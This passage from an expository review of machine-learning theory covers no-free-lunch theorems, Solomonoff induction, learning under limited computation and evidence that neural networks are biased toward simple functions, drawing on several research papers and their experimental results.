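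Suppose each of three boxes, a, b and c, either contains a prize (1) or is empty (0). One searcher opens them in alphabetical order. An adaptive searcher opens b first, then opens a if b held a prize and c if b was empty.

| Contents of a, b, c | Results in alphabetical order | Results of the adaptive searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 011 | 101 |
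| 100 | 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each searcher sees each of the eight possible series of results exactly once. Both therefore find a prize within two boxes in six of the eight cases, and their averages are also equal on any other measure based on the results.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites a later theorem by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. It states that all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the prior gives the same probability to any two functions that contain the same values in different places. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes, every method opens an average of 500.5 boxes to find it.

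The condition fails if position matters. Suppose three boxes hold two prizes, and the prizes are always next to each other. The possible contents are 110 and 011. Opening b first always finds a prize, while opening a first finds one only half the time if the two cases are equally likely.

Hill climbing, a common search method, repeatedly moves to a neighbouring point with a higher value. It works well if nearby points tend to have similar values. On average over all functions, a method that moves downhill finds the maximum just as quickly. Choosing to climb is therefore an inductive bias, even though the program contains no prior.

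Everitt and colleagues replace the uniform distribution over functions with a universal one, which gives a function of complexity K a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. They prove that some search methods then do better than others, including when methods are judged by how many points they test before finding the maximum. But they also prove that no computable method can do much better than random search. When methods are judged by the number of points tested, this is true of incomputable methods too.

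A version of Putnam's argument shows why the advantage is limited. Any computable search method, run on a function that is 0 everywhere, tests some point last. Changing the value at that point to 1 creates a new function, and the method finds the 1 only on its last test. A short program can describe this function by running the search method on the all-zero function and finding its last point, so the new function's share of the universal distribution stays above some fixed level, however many points there are. If this share is one in 1,000, the method must test at least 1,000 points on average when there are a million, and at least a million when there are a billion.

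A preference for simple functions is therefore too weak to make search efficient. A designer who needs fast results has to assume something more specific, such as smoothness, and the resulting search will do badly on simple functions that lack that property.

### What can a learner with limited computing be guaranteed?

A learner with limited time cannot distinguish some simple data from random data. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a secret key, of perhaps 256 bits, into a much longer string. Cryptographers believe that for some generators, no polynomial-time program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Solomonoff induction would learn to predict such a string, losing at most a fixed number of bits in total, however long the string was.

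*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that such data could be predicted efficiently if a fast randomised program could tell strings that have short, fast programs from strings that have no short program at all. Another fast program could then predict sequences from any short, fast generator, once it had seen a sequence sufficiently longer than the generator's description. But the first program could also tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, so it cannot exist if cryptographers are right that no fast program can do this.

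A learner may still be able to answer questions about data it cannot predict. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that receives inputs one at a time and must label each 0 or 1. An unknown process generates the inputs, and each input may depend on all the earlier ones. A fixed rule determines the correct labels.

Learning can fail here even with very simple rules. Suppose the rule assigns 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to the rest. An adversary can choose every new number between the largest one labelled 1 so far and the smallest one labelled 0. Either label is then still possible, so the adversary can make every prediction by a deterministic learner wrong.

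Voitovych and colleagues exclude such adversaries by assuming that a program generates the inputs in polynomial time and that the labelling rule was fixed beforehand. Their learner uses a universal simulator, which produces sample sequences much as running randomly chosen programs for a limited time would. It then works as follows:

1. It draws sample inputs from the simulator and lists every way in which a rule from its hypothesis class could label them.
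2. For each of these labellings, it trains one candidate classifier.
3. It predicts the real labels with the exponential-weights rule, which shifts weight towards the candidates that have made the fewest errors.

One of the candidates learned from the same labels that the true rule gives to the samples, so it will probably agree with the true rule on most inputs of that kind. If the hypothesis class has VC dimension d, the process has a program of K bits within the time limit, and there are T inputs, the expected number of errors is at most about

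d log T + d × K² × 2ᴷ,

apart from constant factors. The same algorithm works for every process within the time limit, without knowing which one generates the inputs.

The term 2ᴷ appears because the simulator rarely produces the kind of sequence the true process does. With K = 20 and d = 1, the second term is about 420 million, so the guarantee is useful only for very simple processes or extremely long sequences. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm that replaces the second term with dK, which is 20 in this example, but its running time is exponential in T. The faster algorithm's running time still contains a factor of about Tᵈ, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 inputs and a VC dimension of 10.

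The true labelling rule must also belong to the hypothesis class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that without this assumption, a learner with only finitely many samples from the simulator can have regret that grows in proportion to T, even for the class of cut-offs. A simulator that can continue any beginning of a sequence removes this problem. Such simulators exist for some physical processes, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can run the universal simulator this way in polynomial time. The learner needs no detailed prior over input processes, but someone still has to choose a hypothesis class that contains the right rule.

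In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much a learner with limited computing can extract from data. They divide the information in the data into two parts. Time-bounded entropy is the part that looks random to the learner, such as the output of a strong pseudorandom generator. Epiplexity is the structure the learner can find, defined as the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the computing limit.

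A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model and add up how far its loss at each step exceeds its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per symbol to 3 over a million symbols, the estimate is a million bits. For random digits, the loss hardly falls, so the estimate is close to zero. It is also small for a simple repeated pattern, because the model learns it almost immediately.

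By this measure, a learner can find more structure in data than the program that generated them contains. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. A learner with unlimited computing could predict the grid by running those rules, but one that cannot run them for enough steps does better to recognise the moving shapes that emerge and learn how they behave. Finzi and colleagues report that data with more epiplexity tend to produce models that do better on new kinds of task, but stress that this is not guaranteed. For example, a model may extract a million bits of structure from records of chess games and still be no better at forecasting the weather.

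## What assumptions do neural networks make?

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, and their designers do not write down a prior over the functions a network may learn. Experiments show that networks still have an inductive bias and that it usually favours simple functions. Researchers disagree about how closely this bias resembles the universal prior, and about whether the comparison helps explain why networks predict well.

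### Fitting random labels

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine which function it computes. Training usually starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent then changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks can memorise random labels. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, call this striking because such networks still generalise well when the labels follow a real pattern. Networks that can memorise random labels have a large VC dimension, so guarantees that require a small VC dimension do not apply to them.

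The training data do not determine which function a network learns either. By the earlier counting argument, almost all the functions that fit the data do about as badly as guessing on new pictures. If trained networks do much better than that, something must bias them towards the few functions that generalise.

One popular explanation is that a large enough network can approximate any function. Ebtekar and colleagues object that the same is true of histograms, which divide the inputs into bins and store one value per bin.

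### The prior in random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for the preference for simple functions in networks small enough to study in detail. Their networks learned Boolean functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by how well its string compresses with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated pieces.

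In one experiment, researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. These frequencies are a prior over functions, and in an ordinary network the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Such a network is therefore biased toward simple functions before it sees any data.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference matters by weakening it. In networks with a certain type of unit, a wider spread of random weights makes complex functions more probable. They trained some networks with a spread of 1 and others with a spread of 8 on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance.

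On simple targets, the network with the weaker preference for simple functions made significantly more errors. Over 1,000 training runs, it typically found functions more complex than the target, while the other network's most common answer was typically simpler. Both networks did badly on very complex targets, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, since most Boolean functions are complex.

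Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. It still failed, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If each extra bit of complexity makes a function 1.5 times less probable, a function with 100 more bits is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times less probable. But each extra bit also doubles the number of functions, so there are about 10³⁰ times as many functions at the higher level, and together they are about 3 × 10¹² times as probable as those at the lower level. If each extra bit instead halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. The network with a spread of 1 came close to this.

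Another experiment rejected every function above a set complexity limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. All of them did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, which a user would not normally know. As the limit rose further, the error of the learner that chose at random grew steadily, but the error of the network with the stronger preference for simple functions hardly changed. A strong enough preference of this kind can therefore substitute for a small hypothesis class.

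Pakman and colleagues describe a calculation that explains why the number of weights need not affect how well a network generalizes. Suppose random weights produce the target function with probability p, and a learner draws random weights until they fit the training data. On average, it needs at most about 1/p draws, so it behaves as if it were choosing from only about 1/p functions. If p is one in a million, 1,000 examples are enough to keep the error below about 2% with about 99% probability, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

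Simple functions have a high p partly because they leave many weights free to vary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of the weight settings in a wide network compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

### Does training add a bias of its own?

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so it could introduce a bias beyond the prior from random weights. Mingard and colleagues found little sign of this in their small networks. Following Bayes' rule, they multiplied that prior by the probability that a function would fit the training data. By their approximation, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 cases. The resulting predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for several targets and training-set sizes.

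Earlier experiments on larger problems gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that these networks did worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated the numbers indirectly. They found that typical networks that fit the data did as well as trained ones or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1 and trained them on small sets of pictures of digits or clothing, in ten categories. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, too many to try every setting, so they took a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and avoided combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. Once the walk visited all combinations about equally, the strength of its avoidance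 of each one gave an estimate of how many weight settings produce that combination. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network. The "random" columns show the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training pictures, and the "trained" columns show the average after gradient descent.

| Training pictures | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
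|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the design of the network already contributes a useful bias. With 30 pictures, gradient descent roughly doubles the accuracy. Its advantage shrinks as the data grow, although there are exceptions. In a deeper network trained on digits, for example, the advantage grew from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points when the number of pictures rose from 300 to 600.

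These results limit how far we can generalise from the Boolean experiments. Mingard and colleagues trained their networks on half or more of all possible inputs, while 600 pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. With so little data, it matters which functions gradient descent tends to find, as well as which functions random weights tend to produce. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks were small and that ordinary networks have continuous weights, so the size of the effect in a large modern network is unknown.

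### One network for unlike kinds of data

A preference for simple functions is useful only if real problems tend to have simple answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems do, and that this is why one kind of network works on very different problems.

Goldblum and colleagues first show that real labels are far from random by using trained networks to compress them. Suppose that 50,000 pictures fall into ten categories, so writing out their labels takes about 166,000 bits. If a network's total log loss on the labels is 25,000 bits and a description of the network takes 50,000, we can recover the labels from the pictures and 75,000 bits. The probability that random labels could be compressed this much is below 2^(−90,000). Goldblum and colleagues found large savings of this kind on picture collections and on most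 of the data tables they tried.

Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture, which suits data where neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of various data tables, for example on airline delays, into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well.

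A bound based on compression accounts for most of this success. If a trained network has a description of K bits and there are n examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With K = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about six percentage points. The trained networks were compressible enough for the bound to come close to their measured errors. The bound does not depend on whether the data are pictures, but it does not explain why training found a compressible network.

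Language models show a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the sequence's shortest formula. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.

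GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so the researchers also tested the older GPT-2 with random weights. Each random network produced a binary sequence of ten symbols. Sequences that repeat a short pattern appeared exponentially more often than those that don't, and training on text strengthened this bias. The untrained networks can also predict how a simple sequence continues better than chance, although their average accuracy over all possible sequences is exactly 1/2.

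Goldblum and colleagues conclude that designers should use very flexible models with a mild preference for simplicity, instead of excluding functions in advance. They combined a small network that does well on small image datasets with a large one that does better on a large dataset, and penalised reliance on the large network. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a flexible model avoids the danger of having no good function to choose, but nothing guarantees that it will generalise unless its preference suits the problem.

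### Networks trained on random programs

Instead of relying on whatever bias a network happens to have, researchers can try to give it the universal prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, did this by training networks on the output of random programs:

1. Draw a random program.
2. Run it on a universal machine and record its output.
3. Train the network to predict each symbol of the output from those before it, using log loss.
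4. Repeat with a new program.

At the start of a sequence, the program generating it is uncertain, so the network predicts best by weighing all the programs that fit the symbols so far. With unlimited data and perfect training, its predictions would equal those of a Bayesian mixture that weights each program by its probability of being drawn. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence only through the symbols it has read.

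Random programs may be arbitrarily long, run forever or print without end, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited program length, running time and output length. The mixture approaches the universal prior as these limits rise. The researchers also drew some kinds of program more often than others, which gave 137 times as many interesting programs. As with the other random sources discussed earlier, sampling this way still produces a universal prior, but for a different reference machine, so choosing how to draw the programs also means choosing the machine.

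One test used data from random context trees, the hypotheses that MC-AIXI-CTW uses. The optimal predictor for such data is known, and the largest networks of two standard designs matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Large networks trained on program outputs also did well on other tasks, and larger networks generally did better.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a second network, the generator, writes the programs. Both the generator and the learner start from random weights. A universal machine runs the programs, and the learner takes one training step to predict their output. The generator earns a reward when the learner makes progress on its programs, so it tends to write programs that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also trains on older programs to avoid forgetting them, and on altered copies to encourage new ones. The distribution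 of programs changes as the learner improves, whereas in Grau-Moya and colleagues' theory the learner approaches a single prior fixed in advance.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even training a network on perfect samples from the universal prior does not determine how it will behave on sequences it has not seen. If it predicts those sequences well, it must already have had a suitable bias before this training.

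### What a small approximation error can cost

Real training never reaches the ideal mixture exactly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a network whose expected total log loss, over sequences drawn from the mixture, is η bits above the minimum. They measure its predictions by the squared error introduced earlier, summed over the whole sequence. The network's total error, averaged over environments with the prior as weights, exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most 0.69η. But in a single environment with prior weight w, the excess can be of the order of η/w.

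The proof uses a sequence whose beginning is improbable under the mixture. Suppose the beginning has a probability of one in a million, nearly all of it from the hypothesis that predicts the whole sequence correctly. We change the predictor so that its next 10,000 predictions after this beginning are all 1/2. Because the beginning is so rare, each change adds at most a millionth of a bit to the expected log loss, and all of them together add at most 0.01 bits. But on the sequence itself, the changed predictions add 5,000 to the squared error, while the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most about 14.

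A network can therefore score very well on average and still fail badly on rare problems. It is also much more sensitive than the ideal mixture to the choice of reference machine. If we train on one machine's prior and test on another's, with translators of c bits between them, the ideal mixture's excess error grows in proportion to c. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound adds a term proportional to 4ᶜ × η. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, 4ᶜ × η is about 10,000.

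A designer can limit the excess error on an important but rare family of problems by drawing more training sequences from it. If a tenth of the sequences come from that family, the theory implies that the excess error on it is at most of the order of log 10 + 10η, however rare the family was before. The designer has to know in advance which problems will be important, so choosing the training data amounts to choosing a prior.

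### Does deep learning approximate Solomonoff induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that the leading AI systems roughly follow a prior that favours short programs. They cite the measured preference of neural networks for simplicity and the trend towards networks that can perform more general computations, for instance by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Trained language models can also pick up a new pattern from their input text without changing their weights, and some researchers argue that this resembles Bayesian updating. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether the preference found in networks with random weights extends to all short programs.

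Goldblum and colleagues describe a difference between Solomonoff induction and transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers perform a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms. As a result, on some easily described problems with a recursive structure, they learn shortcuts that fail on new cases, whereas Solomonoff induction would learn the short program that solves the problem.

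Sterkenburg doubts that comparing neural networks to Solomonoff induction explains anything. He cites Goldblum and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues, and a 2025 paper by Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, as recent examples of the comparison. Mingard and colleagues use Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. They see a similarity to Solomonoff induction because their networks allow every function but are strongly biased toward simple ones. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between the networks' prior and a popular compression method may be important. But any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some code, so he sees no reason to treat this one as a stand-in for a universal standard.

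How complex a function appears can depend heavily on the measure used. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, list several measures for Boolean functions, including Lempel–Ziv complexity and the number of operations in a short logical formula of a standard form. A very short program can compute the function that gives 1 if an odd number of its seven inputs are 1, but a formula of that form needs 64 terms, the most that any function of seven inputs can need. Mingard and colleagues report similar results under other measures. This makes the finding more robust for the functions they sampled, but it does not show that networks favour every function with a short program.

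Sterkenburg's objection is weaker against Grau-Moya and colleagues, who fixed a machine and limits before training, so we can compare a network's predictions with those of one particular mixture. For a network trained on ordinary data, nobody has specified the machine or how close the match must be, which makes it hard to test whether the network approximates Solomonoff induction. The evidence supports the narrower claim that networks favour simplicity by several common measures.

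Even an exact match would not justify the bias. Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks will generalise widely because real data sets share a simple structure. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what this simplicity is relative to, and why we should expect it to continue. The evidence for it comes from past data sets, so the counting argument for learning to learn applies here too. Ebtekar and colleagues instead propose a bias towards accessible programs, which has a guarantee against accessible rivals, but nobody has proved that a trained network comes close to the predictor with that guarantee.

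Sterkenburg advises finding out which kinds of data suit a network's bias and which do not. Mingard and colleagues did this on a small scale with simple and complex Boolean targets.
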